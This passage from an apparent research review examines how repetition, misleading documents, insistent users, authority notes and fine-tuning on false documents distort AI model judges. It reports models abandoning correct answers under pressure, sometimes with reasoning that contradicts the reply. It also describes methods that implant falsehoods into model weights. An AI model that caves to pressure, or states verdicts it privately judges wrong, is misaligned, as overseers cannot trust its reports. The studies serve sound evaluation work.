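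Another experiment tested whether the shifts came from the sentences most relevant to each question. The researchers either removed up to 200 of these sentences from a text or gave the model only the most relevant ones. Across three conservative works and ten survey topics, Grok 4 changed its view in 90% of cases after reading the full text, in at least 83% when the relevant sentences were removed, and in 77% after reading only the ten most relevant sentences.

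Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall outlook matters more than its specific information. But ten sentences had most of the effect of a book, which also suggests that much of the text was redundant. The samples were small. The combinations of text and topic were also unusually influential, since a 90% rate is far above Grok 4's average of 27.2%.

### Arguments about questions with a right answer

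*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) avoided contested values by using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Each model wrote arguments for the wrong options in one session. In a fresh session, it answered the question and, if it was right, read one of these arguments and answered again. No user in the prompt insisted on the argument, which removed most of the social pressure.

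Seven models changed an average of 48.4%, 47.3%, 48.5% and 50.2% of their correct answers to wrong ones when the arguments were 1, 3, 5 and 10 sentences long, respectively. A tenfold increase in length therefore made almost no difference to the average.

The average combines models that responded differently to length. GPT-5.1 abandoned 25.1% of its correct answers after one sentence and 21.3% after ten, but the decrease was not statistically reliable. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the figure rose reliably, from 36.3% to 45.8%. The choice of model mattered far more than length. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct answers abandoned ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across models.

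The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning, though this reasoning might have helped a model find the flaw in a longer argument. Ten sentences is also little text compared with the whole dossier a judge works through.

### One false document or five

The best evidence on factual claims in longer tasks comes from research agents, which search for sources and write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added zero to five misleading documents to the sources for each of 100 research tasks. The misleading documents for a task all supported the same false conclusion, which the researchers had checked against authoritative sources. They counted a report as wrong only if it endorsed that conclusion.

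The researchers tested two open-source research systems, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The table shows the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| Misleading documents | Open-source systems, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| 1 | 54.7 | 27 |
| 2 | 59.5 | Not reported |
| 3 | 61.0 | 54 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 50 to 56 |
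| 5 | 58.3 | 50 to 56 |

In the open-source systems, the first document accounted for nearly all of the effect, but Gemini Deep Research's rate doubled between one document and three before levelling off. An operator can't assume that a second or third document is harmless just because it made little difference to another system.

The documents' style affected the conclusions more than their number did. In the open-source systems, documents styled as research papers led to the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for those styled as social media posts. Five models with search tools had each classified every document as misleading when checking it separately. A system can therefore rely on a claim that it has classified as false in a different task, as with the wrong answers in Kawada and Kellis's logic problems.

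Quality also mattered more than quantity in *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had models rate their belief in false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5's average rating for the hardest set was 1.94 when it saw no evidence and 1.72 when it saw rough drafts of fabricated evidence. The average rose to 3.91 after three rounds of editing had removed the drafts' obvious errors.

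One piece of the edited evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85%, and further pieces added less. Part of this increase may be reasonable, because the models could not check the evidence and human experts also judged 89.5% of it credible. A judge with search tools could do better, though results from research agents show that search does not guarantee better judgments.

### A longer session or more text

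Adding documents to a single question differs from working through a long session, and *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested both with small models. When the share of misleading documents behind a single question rose from zero to half, the rate of dangerous answers did not rise steadily, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B it stayed between 5% and 21%. In four-turn conversations, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 17% in the first turn, 22% in the second, 91% in the third and 64% in the fourth.

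Errors therefore built up over several turns, though not steadily. The results average conversations in which the misleading documents arrived at different times, so the jump may partly reflect that timing. Models this small are also a poor guide to the judges that companies use in 2026.

Newer models can still be very sensitive to a single passage. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested eight models on everyday decisions between a more cautious and a less cautious option. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time without any extra text, but less than 1% of the time after a passage about things going wrong elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 moved about 40 percentage points towards caution after accounts of failure, and about as far away from it after accounts of success.

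Neither option was wrong, so this result doesn't show that the newer models made errors. Another experiment had right answers but tested only five open-weight models. The models read passages about everyday activities and then accepted or rejected claims about wind energy. The passages neither stated nor supported the false claims, yet the models' acceptance of them rose by 14 percentage points more than their acceptance of true claims.

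The passages may have weakened the models' discrimination, but a threshold shift could also produce much of this pattern, because the models already accepted about 89% of the true claims and had little room to accept more. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the effect grows, fades or corrects itself over a long session.

If a model acts on its verdicts, its stated views are an incomplete measure of the danger. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate false notices, such as demands for payment, and then asked them to act. The models carried out the harmful action for between 27% and 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Without the rating step, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average. Asking for a verdict can therefore change what the model does next, which complicates any experiment that measures both verdicts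 and actions.

### Why the curves differ

Each demonstration gives the model evidence about what kind of answer fits the context. Fifty consistent examples of unusual behaviour are stronger evidence of a rule than a single example, which might be an exception. If the model starts with a strong leaning the other way, it needs more evidence before its behaviour changes, so the demonstrated behaviour increases slowly at first and then rapidly.

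Longer arguments had more effect on some of the smaller models but no reliable effect on GPT-5.1. A ten-sentence argument can make its main point in the first sentence. The other nine may add support, but they also give a capable model more chances to notice a mistake, which could explain the difference. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment never reached the false conclusions without the misleading documents, so the first document introduced both the idea and the evidence for it. Later documents that pointed to the same conclusion should add much less if the model treats them as related to the first, or if its own report already endorses the claim.

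A book covers many subjects, so a longer extract can affect the answers to more questions. The percentage of changed answers may then rise with length even if the model moves no further on any single question. The percentage may also stay flat while the model becomes more certain of falsehoods it has already accepted, because its answers to those questions have already changed.

The timing of misleading material can also matter more than its amount. The open-source research systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when misleading documents entered at the start of the work, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the final report. Later documents left the systems less time to find contrary evidence, so a short exposure just before a verdict could do more damage than a longer one earlier in the session.

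## When does social pressure change a model judge's verdict?

A false claim often reaches a model judge with the support of a person or another agent. For example, a user keeps objecting to a verdict, a note in the prompt reports what an expert decided, or several other agents agree on an answer. Bare repetition adds only another copy of the claim, whereas a supporter may know something the judge does not, but may also add pressure that has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

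### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is training on human approval. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the second model scores highly. People with a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. If they do, the second model learns to score agreement highly, and the chatbot learns to agree.

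In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) trace this explanation to two early studies. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models shift towards beliefs the user has expressed. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user.

The same thing happened in a product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being too agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had weakened the main training signal that held sycophancy in check. User feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it.

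A model judge is usually a chatbot of this kind with different instructions, so it could have the same tendency.

### A user who keeps insisting

Early tests of sycophancy often challenged a model only once. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) extended the conversation to five turns and recorded how soon the model first changed its position under pressure and how often its position changed.

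*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of up to 25 turns. Each conversation opened with a question that rested on a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure of the assumption, never conceded, and answered every reply with a new one-sentence argument. Sonnet 5 also graded the replies, recording a collapse only if the model under test asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice. A second set of questions rested on stereotypes about groups of people.

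The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations that had ended in collapse by each turn. Conversations without a collapse count as 25 in the average turn.

| Model | False assumptions: turn 5 / turn 25 | Average turn | Stereotypes: turn 5 / turn 25 | Average turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 / 97 | 6.0 | 41 / 62 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 / 92 | 7.8 | 30 / 55 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 / 74 | 11.0 | 9 / 21 | 21.5 |
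| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 / 65 | 14.7 | 0 / 20 | 22.6 |

The figures for false assumptions include two to eight questions per model on which the first answer was already wrong. Without these, the collapse rate at turn 25 still ranges from 64% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted pressure better on stereotypes because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no similar training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user.

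The collapse rates at turn 25 may be somewhat too high. Each conversation ended the first time the grader recorded a collapse, so the grader's errors could accumulate. If the grader wrongly recorded a collapse in 1% of turns, it would wrongly end 22% of conversations within 25 turns. A human checker agreed with the grader on 88% of 100 sampled turns.

The simulated user was also unusually resourceful. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed by turn 5 in 50% of conversations with this adaptive user, compared with 20% when a fixed script of objections was used instead. The model's position weakened after 44% of turns that used emotional appeals and 20% of turns that used appeals to logic. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when a model was already wavering.

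Anthropic's safety report for Claude Sonnet 5 (its system card) describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. This is compatible with a 74% collapse rate, since a model can be less sycophantic than its predecessor and still give way to a user who argues for long enough.

Some of these models write out their reasoning before they reply. Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning at the points where the models gave in to a false assumption. It still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports the same pattern over eight turns of pushback on multiple-choice questions. In models with strong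 reasoning, the most common failure was correct reasoning throughout followed by a wrong final answer.

In these cases, social pressure seems to have changed the model's verdict but not its belief, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. An operator who stores only the verdicts would not know that the right answer had appeared in the reasoning.

### The same arguments, side by side

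A judge normally compares answers rather than defending its own against a user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether this protects it from social pressure. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice questions from five collections. They then paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, so that the model's original answer was correct in about half the pairs.

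In one condition, a follow-up message in the conversation gave the conflicting answer and its reasoning. Other follow-ups gave only the conflicting answer, in formal or casual wording. In a separate condition, the same model saw both answers in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one.

The table shows how often models adopted the conflicting answer, averaged over all eight. The last two columns use the signal detection formulas from the first section, with adoption of a correct conflicting answer counted as a hit and adoption of a wrong one as a false alarm.

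| How the challenge arrived | Adopted when correct | Adopted when wrong | Discrimination (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 55.7% | 31.1% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Follow-up, with reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Follow-up, answer only, formal wording | 31.7% | 16.4% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 0.56 | −0.09 |
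| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 0.77 | −1.08 |

When the eight models judged side by side, they abandoned 31.1% of their correct answers, down from 45.2%. For one of them, GPT-4o mini, the share rose from 26.8% to 35.7%.

In the conversation, a user is present, the challenge comes last in the context, and the model has already given an answer. Any of these differences from the other condition could explain part of the gap.

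Wording alone had a larger effect than the judge's role. Models accepted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after the formal answer-only challenge and 75.7% of the time after "The answer should be C", although both name an answer and give no reasons. The confident wording had this effect almost entirely by lowering the models' threshold for accepting a challenge, right or wrong, rather than by making them worse at telling the two apart. The estimates of this threshold (c) and of the ability to tell right challenges from wrong ones (d') are approximate because they come from averages over quite different models. All eight models also predate those in the 25-turn conversations.

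### A note from an authority

Many model judges can now run code, query a database or open a file to check whether another AI system did what it was told. This should make them less dependent on anyone's opinion.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested the effect of social pressure on four model judges. They used five collections of completed tasks, where automatic checks had established whether the work succeeded. Each judge first assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The judge assessed the task three more times with the same tools.

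| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with notes against its correct verdicts only | Accuracy with notes against all its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

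The false note overturned about a quarter of correct verdicts. The rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note and the least accurate with false ones, so an operator can't choose a robust judge by baseline accuracy alone.

Sonnet 4.6's advantage is smaller than it appears. It had produced the work under review in two of the five collections, which may have made it less likely to fault that work. On the other three, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 21% of its correct verdicts after seeing the note, while Opus 4.7 reversed 40%. Some verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun even without the note.

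In one case, a judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 customer records had been transferred correctly. Without the note, it passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made the same checks and acknowledged that they indicated success, but failed the work out of deference to the expert. A panel of three models classified 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's as cases like this, where the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. The open-weight judges more often stopped checking early or invented a reason to agree.

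Another experiment varied the note's wording. Sonnet 4.6 had to mark which types of error appeared in failed work, and Brown and colleagues measured what share of the remaining types it added after reading a note:

- 65% when an expert's note asserted that the errors were present, but 22% when it asked the judge to verify them
- 80% when a differently worded note named a domain expert as its source, 62% when it named nobody, and 38% when it named an earlier model judge
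- 62% when the note used "definitely", and 22% when it used "possibly"

A confident assertion therefore kept most of its effect when no authority backed it. On the original pass-or-fail task, a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over judges and collections, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

The notes more easily persuaded judges to fail good work than to pass bad work in four of the five collections. The exception was software repairs, where false notes reversed 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct failures. For a judge that guards against harmful output, failing good work is the less dangerous error.

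### Agreement among peers

When several agents work on a question together, a judge may see their discussion as well as the final answer. The discussion can change the answer, and it can also change how the judge rates that answer. A study that only compares scores before and after a discussion can't separate these two effects.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether seeing a discussion changes how model judges rate the same answer. An agent first answered a factual question alone. It then saw statements from six named people, who all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split, and it answered again. Six judges rated this final answer from 1 to 5, once without the discussion and once with it. The answer was identical both times, so a consistent difference in ratings has to come from the judge's response to the discussion.

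The discussion changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated the probability that each answer endorsed the chosen falsehood. The average was 14.2% when the agent answered a second time without discussion. It rose to 32.6% after discussion with peers who were unanimously wrong, but fell only to 9.0% when the peers were unanimously correct.

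Repetition explained little of this. Judges who had not seen the discussion rated the resulting answers almost the same when a claim appeared six times without names as when it appeared once, with differences between −0.01 and +0.02 points. Attributing the statements to named people lowered the ratings by a further 0.07 to 0.15 points. These averages seem to combine correct and wrong claims, so opposite effects of repetition may have cancelled out.

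The judges' own response to the discussion is harder to interpret. Guerra and colleagues estimated a number γ for each judge with a model of this form:

log odds of a higher rating = (terms for the answer and the judge) + γ × d

Here d is 1 if all the peers were correct, 0 if they were split, and −1 if they were all wrong. For Mistral-7B, γ was 0.64 on TruthfulQA, so seeing peers who were all correct multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9, and seeing peers who were all wrong divided them by the same factor. Gemma-2-9B (−0.33), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.24), GPT-5.4-mini (−0.17) and GPT-4o (−0.10) moved in the opposite direction, while Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear effect.

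The formula for γ doesn't include whether the answer agreed with the peers, so a negative γ may not mean that the judge resisted them. A judge could raise its ratings after seeing peers give wrong answers because an answer that repeats their mistake now seems corroborated, which would be conformity. It could also raise them without conforming, because a correct answer looks better beside six wrong ones.

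Most of these judges are small and were not very good at recognising correct answers in the first place. The four smallest rated known correct answers 3.91 on average and known wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer for reference, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The experiment shows that a visible discussion can distort a judge's ratings, but it is weak evidence about which way a larger judge's ratings would move.

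### When a judge should defer

A judge that ignored everyone would also make mistakes. Suppose it has to choose between pass and fail, and a reviewer who looked at the work independently disagrees with it. If q is the probability that the judge's own verdict is right, and p is how often the reviewer is right, the odds in favour of the judge's verdict become

q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p

A judge that is 80% sure of its verdict puts the odds that it is right at 4 to 1. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so the judge should change its verdict. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time, the judge should keep its verdict. With two possible verdicts, the judge should defer whenever the reviewer is more reliable than the judge is on that item.

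This makes some of the reversals in Brown and colleagues' experiment more reasonable. Opus 4.7 was right 76% of the time on its own, so it would be right more often if it deferred to a real expert who was right 90% of the time. It had no information showing that the researchers had written each note to contradict it. The database case is much harder to defend. If the judge's 99% confidence was justified, disagreement from an expert who is right 95% of the time should have lowered it only to 84%.

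The notes also led judges to correct some mistakes. In Brown and colleagues' test of safeguards, telling Sonnet 4.6 to distrust any earlier review cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut its helpful ones from 30% to 12%. They classified only about a third of helpful reversals across the four judges as the result of better checking, so some of the helpful reversals lost were correct only by luck.

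Shapira and colleagues argue that much sycophancy is ordinary updating on new information, but with too much weight on the user's word. They took questions that four frontier models had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models adopted the same wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy rose. But the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

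Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would, and that its score depended only on accuracy. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This result may not conflict with the conversations in which models conceded against their own reasoning, because those involved many rounds of argument and emotional appeals, while this test used a single claim. A model could treat one claim as evidence and still give in to repeated pressure for another reason.

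A low sycophancy score may mean that a model is stubborn. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the suggestions from credible sources, which had better support.

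Changing one's mind after a doctor's diagnosis would not count as sycophancy, because the doctor has brought new information. A study that aims to count only capitulation therefore has to control what the speaker could know. *Pander Score* (2026) chooses questions on which a user is unlikely to have evidence the model lacks, writes prompts that express a belief without offering evidence, and filters out any prompts that offer evidence anyway.

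*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models gave way to an unsupported objection and how often they corrected themselves after seeing evidence. If a model's first answer was correct, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with relevant evidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to the objection in 70.5% of cases and corrected itself after the evidence in 60.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 17.1% and 53.7%. The two rates come from different questions, and a model may be less confident in its wrong answers, so the comparison would be more reliable if each kind of message followed both correct and wrong answers.

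Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist objections that came without evidence. On a fact-checking task, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also corrected itself after seeing evidence 53.7 points less often. Training this model on both behaviours together avoided most of that loss. But across the four models, joint training failed to improve both behaviours on seven of the sixteen combinations of model and task.

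## What happens when a model is trained on repeated falsehoods?

A fresh context removes the effects of repetition, long arguments and social pressure on a model judge, because none of these changes its weights. Training does change them, and a developer can train falsehoods into an overseer without meaning to:

- She may fine-tune a judge (train it further on a narrow task) on logs of the material it has reviewed.
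- She may update the model behind the judge on recent web text, where popular hoaxes appear many times.
- She may fit a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) to labels from raters whose standards have moved.

Whether a log does harm probably depends on which of its words the training rewards. Developers train language models to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ m_t × log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

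Here w_t is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it, and m_t is 1 for tokens the developer counts and 0 for those she leaves out. Training makes the counted tokens more probable. Suppose a judge model is trained on a log that contains a hoax followed by the verdict "reject". If the developer counts the whole log, the model learns to write the hoax as well as to reject it. Counting only the verdict trains the model to reject the hoax without rewarding it for producing one.

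In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on conversations in which a chatbot asserted a falsehood. The falsehood took hold less strongly when they left the user's messages out of the loss, even though the chatbot's replies still asserted it. A judge that rejects false claims doesn't assert them in its replies, so leaving the reviewed material out of the loss should protect it even better, but they did not test a judge.

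### A claim in the weights and a claim in the prompt

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated one false claim as established fact, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. For comparison, they gave the original model the same claim in the most convincing prompt they could find.

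Both models used most claims in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven. But when another model argued against the claim for four turns, or the instructions included a warning that the model had just learned something false, the prompted model often dropped the claim and the trained model usually kept it. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. More reasoning rarely helped. Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

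In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about a thousand facts so that it would treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. It still abandoned a false fact under pressure more readily than models with the fact trained into their weights.

They also found that training a model on one false fact damaged its answers about other things. They asked the model whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, and compared the average probability it gave to "real" for each group. The gap between the two averages shrank after the training, although scores on three standard capability tests changed no more than noise would explain. A judge with this damage would be worse at spotting made-up things that its training never mentioned, and general benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

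### Overwriting facts a model already knows

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new text. They took 52 well-established facts and wrote a plausible false alternative to each, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. They restated both versions in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedias and other sources. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on this text for about 12,000 steps. The false versions made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text.

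They defined a model's belief about a fact as

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

which is positive when the model gives the true answer the higher probability. They also took a similar measure, using only the first token of each answer, at every layer of the network (the successive stages of computation between the input and the predicted token). To do this they applied the model's final output step to its unfinished computation at each layer, a technique called the logit lens.

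| False share of the training text | Answers that gave the falsehood, all models | Average belief at the last layer, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55% | −7.3 |

At a value of −1.5, the false answer's first token is about 4.5 times as probable as the true answer's, and at −7.3 it is about 1,500 times as probable. According to the abstract, over 55% of answers flipped across the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results show this only at 90% and above.

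The share of answers that matched neither the correct answer nor the falsehood stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the falsehoods mostly replaced correct answers rather than just making the models unsure. The change tended to come suddenly, after the model's preferences had hardly moved for a long time, so a developer who tested a judge early in such an update might find nothing wrong.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in the last third of the layers. Across all 52 questions, the middle layers favoured neither the true nor the false answer on average. The question about the fastest animal was not typical. After being trained to answer "tiger", the model still favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28 of 36, then switched sharply. The average result doesn't show that the correct fact survives and only the final steps go wrong, though this example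 might suggest it.

Churina and colleagues tested whether the damage could be reversed by copying a clean model's internal state at a chosen layer into the corrupted model while it answered. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but it worked less well when the corrupted model favored the falsehood more strongly. The method helps locate the damage but has little practical use as a repair, since anyone with the clean model could use that instead.

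The training text contained only statements about the 52 facts, whereas real updates are much more varied. This narrow training damaged the models in other ways. Early in training, they could fluently defend a falsehood, for example by saying that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. Later, they often repeated the same phrase over and over. Their commonsense reasoning also got much worse, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which an operator might well use to check a judge, changed little in most conditions.

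The experiment also can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of seeing fewer true statements, because each added false statement replaced a true one. Slocum and colleagues offer better evidence on repetition. They held the length of training constant and found that a small set of documents repeated many times implanted plausible falsehoods about as well as a large set of distinct ones. For one blatant falsehood, however, belief was 80% with 40,000 distinct documents but 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. Models trained on more varied documents were also more likely to apply a falsehood in indirectly related tasks.

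### A false story in mostly ordinary text

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested a more realistic mixture, in which 100 false passages made up only 1.76% of the training tokens. The passages came from Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, New South Wales police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

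The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. They then asked every trained model 12 questions about the fires, only two of which mentioned arson or deliberate lighting. The models asserted that police had arrested people for arson in:

- 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts
- 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts
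- 1 of 36 after training on neutral text

The three runs on false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers, while no run in the other conditions produced more than one. The effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Even with correction, half of the answers gave a wrong number of charges.

Only 7 of the 15 false answers contained the number 183. The other eight gave figures such as 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a check for "183" would have missed them. It could also have flagged correct answers, because 183 was the true number of people facing legal action.

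A further experiment showed why the number was such a poor guide. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts so that the number and the legal claim varied separately. Models trained on posts that mentioned arson arrests but gave the correct number, 24, made false arrest claims in 58% of their answers. When the posts gave the incorrect number, 183, but correctly referred to charges, the models made no false arrest claims, although they repeated the number in 42% of answers. The models had learned the arrest claim from the posts' wording, and could state it with almost any number.

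### Direct questions and the verdicts built on them

Asking a judge directly about a falsehood can also give a misleading measure of the damage. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, for example, that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one 96% to 100% of the time.

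The models then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four cities. A fixed rule used their answers to choose one city out of eight. Compared with training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because inconsistent answers often led the rule to choose a city that was neither the true nor the false capital. With less training on false statements, the models sometimes still named the correct capital when asked directly, even though their game choices shifted towards the false one.

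If a judge's verdict depends on several facts, as it often does, a direct question about one of them may therefore exaggerate the damage or miss it. The researchers also tried to undo it:

- **More training without the falsehoods** did not remove them. The number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.
- **Training on the true facts** restored the preference for the right capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, accuracy was 10.8%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 88.4% for models that had the same correction but no false training.
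- **Putting correct information in the prompt** removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers in the bushfire experiment, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

The very poor result after correction came from three runs of a small model trained on data in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the data included both the false statements and the true ones, game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Even so, going back to a version of the judge from before the false training looks safer than trying to correct the damage with more training.

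### Does marking a document as false help?

For human readers, a correction tied to a particular claim works much better than a general warning. A developer might hope that labelling false documents would similarly protect a model that trains on them. Slocum and colleagues compared several kinds of marking:

| Marking in the training text | Effect on belief in the falsehood |
|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Reduced for blatant falsehoods, little or no change for plausible ones |
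| The same sentence plus a summary of which parts are false | Much the same |
| A false account labelled as false, with an instruction to pretend it is true, above each document | Prevented for blatant falsehoods, only partly reduced for others |
| The same label and instruction in the system prompt of a chat | Prevented throughout, once the instruction was gone |

The models could recognise the disclaimers, and when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily identified the documents as false. But even with a disclaimer at the top, the loss still rewards predicting the false text below it.

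Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because the model learned the falsehood as part of a role, separate from its normal answers. Training may also do less to store a claim in the model's weights if the prompt already states it. Sutradhar and Roger placed each fact in a tag before the documents about it, with no warning that it might be false. When they changed the weights in small steps, the model's belief in the fact rose only when the tag was present. With larger steps, the model asserted the fact without the tag too. Stating the claim in advance can't be the whole explanation, because the disclaimer that summarised the false parts also did this and gave little protection.

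A marker may work better if the model has already learned what it predicts. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers trained a model on statements with two meaningless tags, one of which consistently marked reliable information. In later training, the model absorbed new statements more when they had the reliable tag than when they had the other. *Taken out of context* (2023) similarly found that models learned to give the answers of the more reliable of two named news sources. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that adding or removing well-known people and institutions in their documents made no difference. Their disclaimers had no such track record in the training data, which could explain why they failed. However, none of these experiments compared the two approaches directly.

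Models don't fully follow a warning in their context either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted their answers towards a predictor's even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%.

When each false claim is paired with a correction, the model learns to produce the correction instead of the claim. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from four open-weight families on truthful text mixed with such pairs, which made up 5% to 10% of the tokens. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 percentage points and rejection of misinformation by 30. These results suggest that the method improves general resistance to falsehoods, but they don't show whether a correction fully cancels the effect of the claim it is paired with.

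### When the raters' standards have moved

Human raters can pass errors on to a model even when its training data contains no false documents. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while working distort her labels, and whether reward models then learn the distortion. None of the experiments described here trained reward models on labels from the same raters before and after long exposure to falsehoods. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the labels.

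A reward model gives each answer in a pair a score, r, chosen so that

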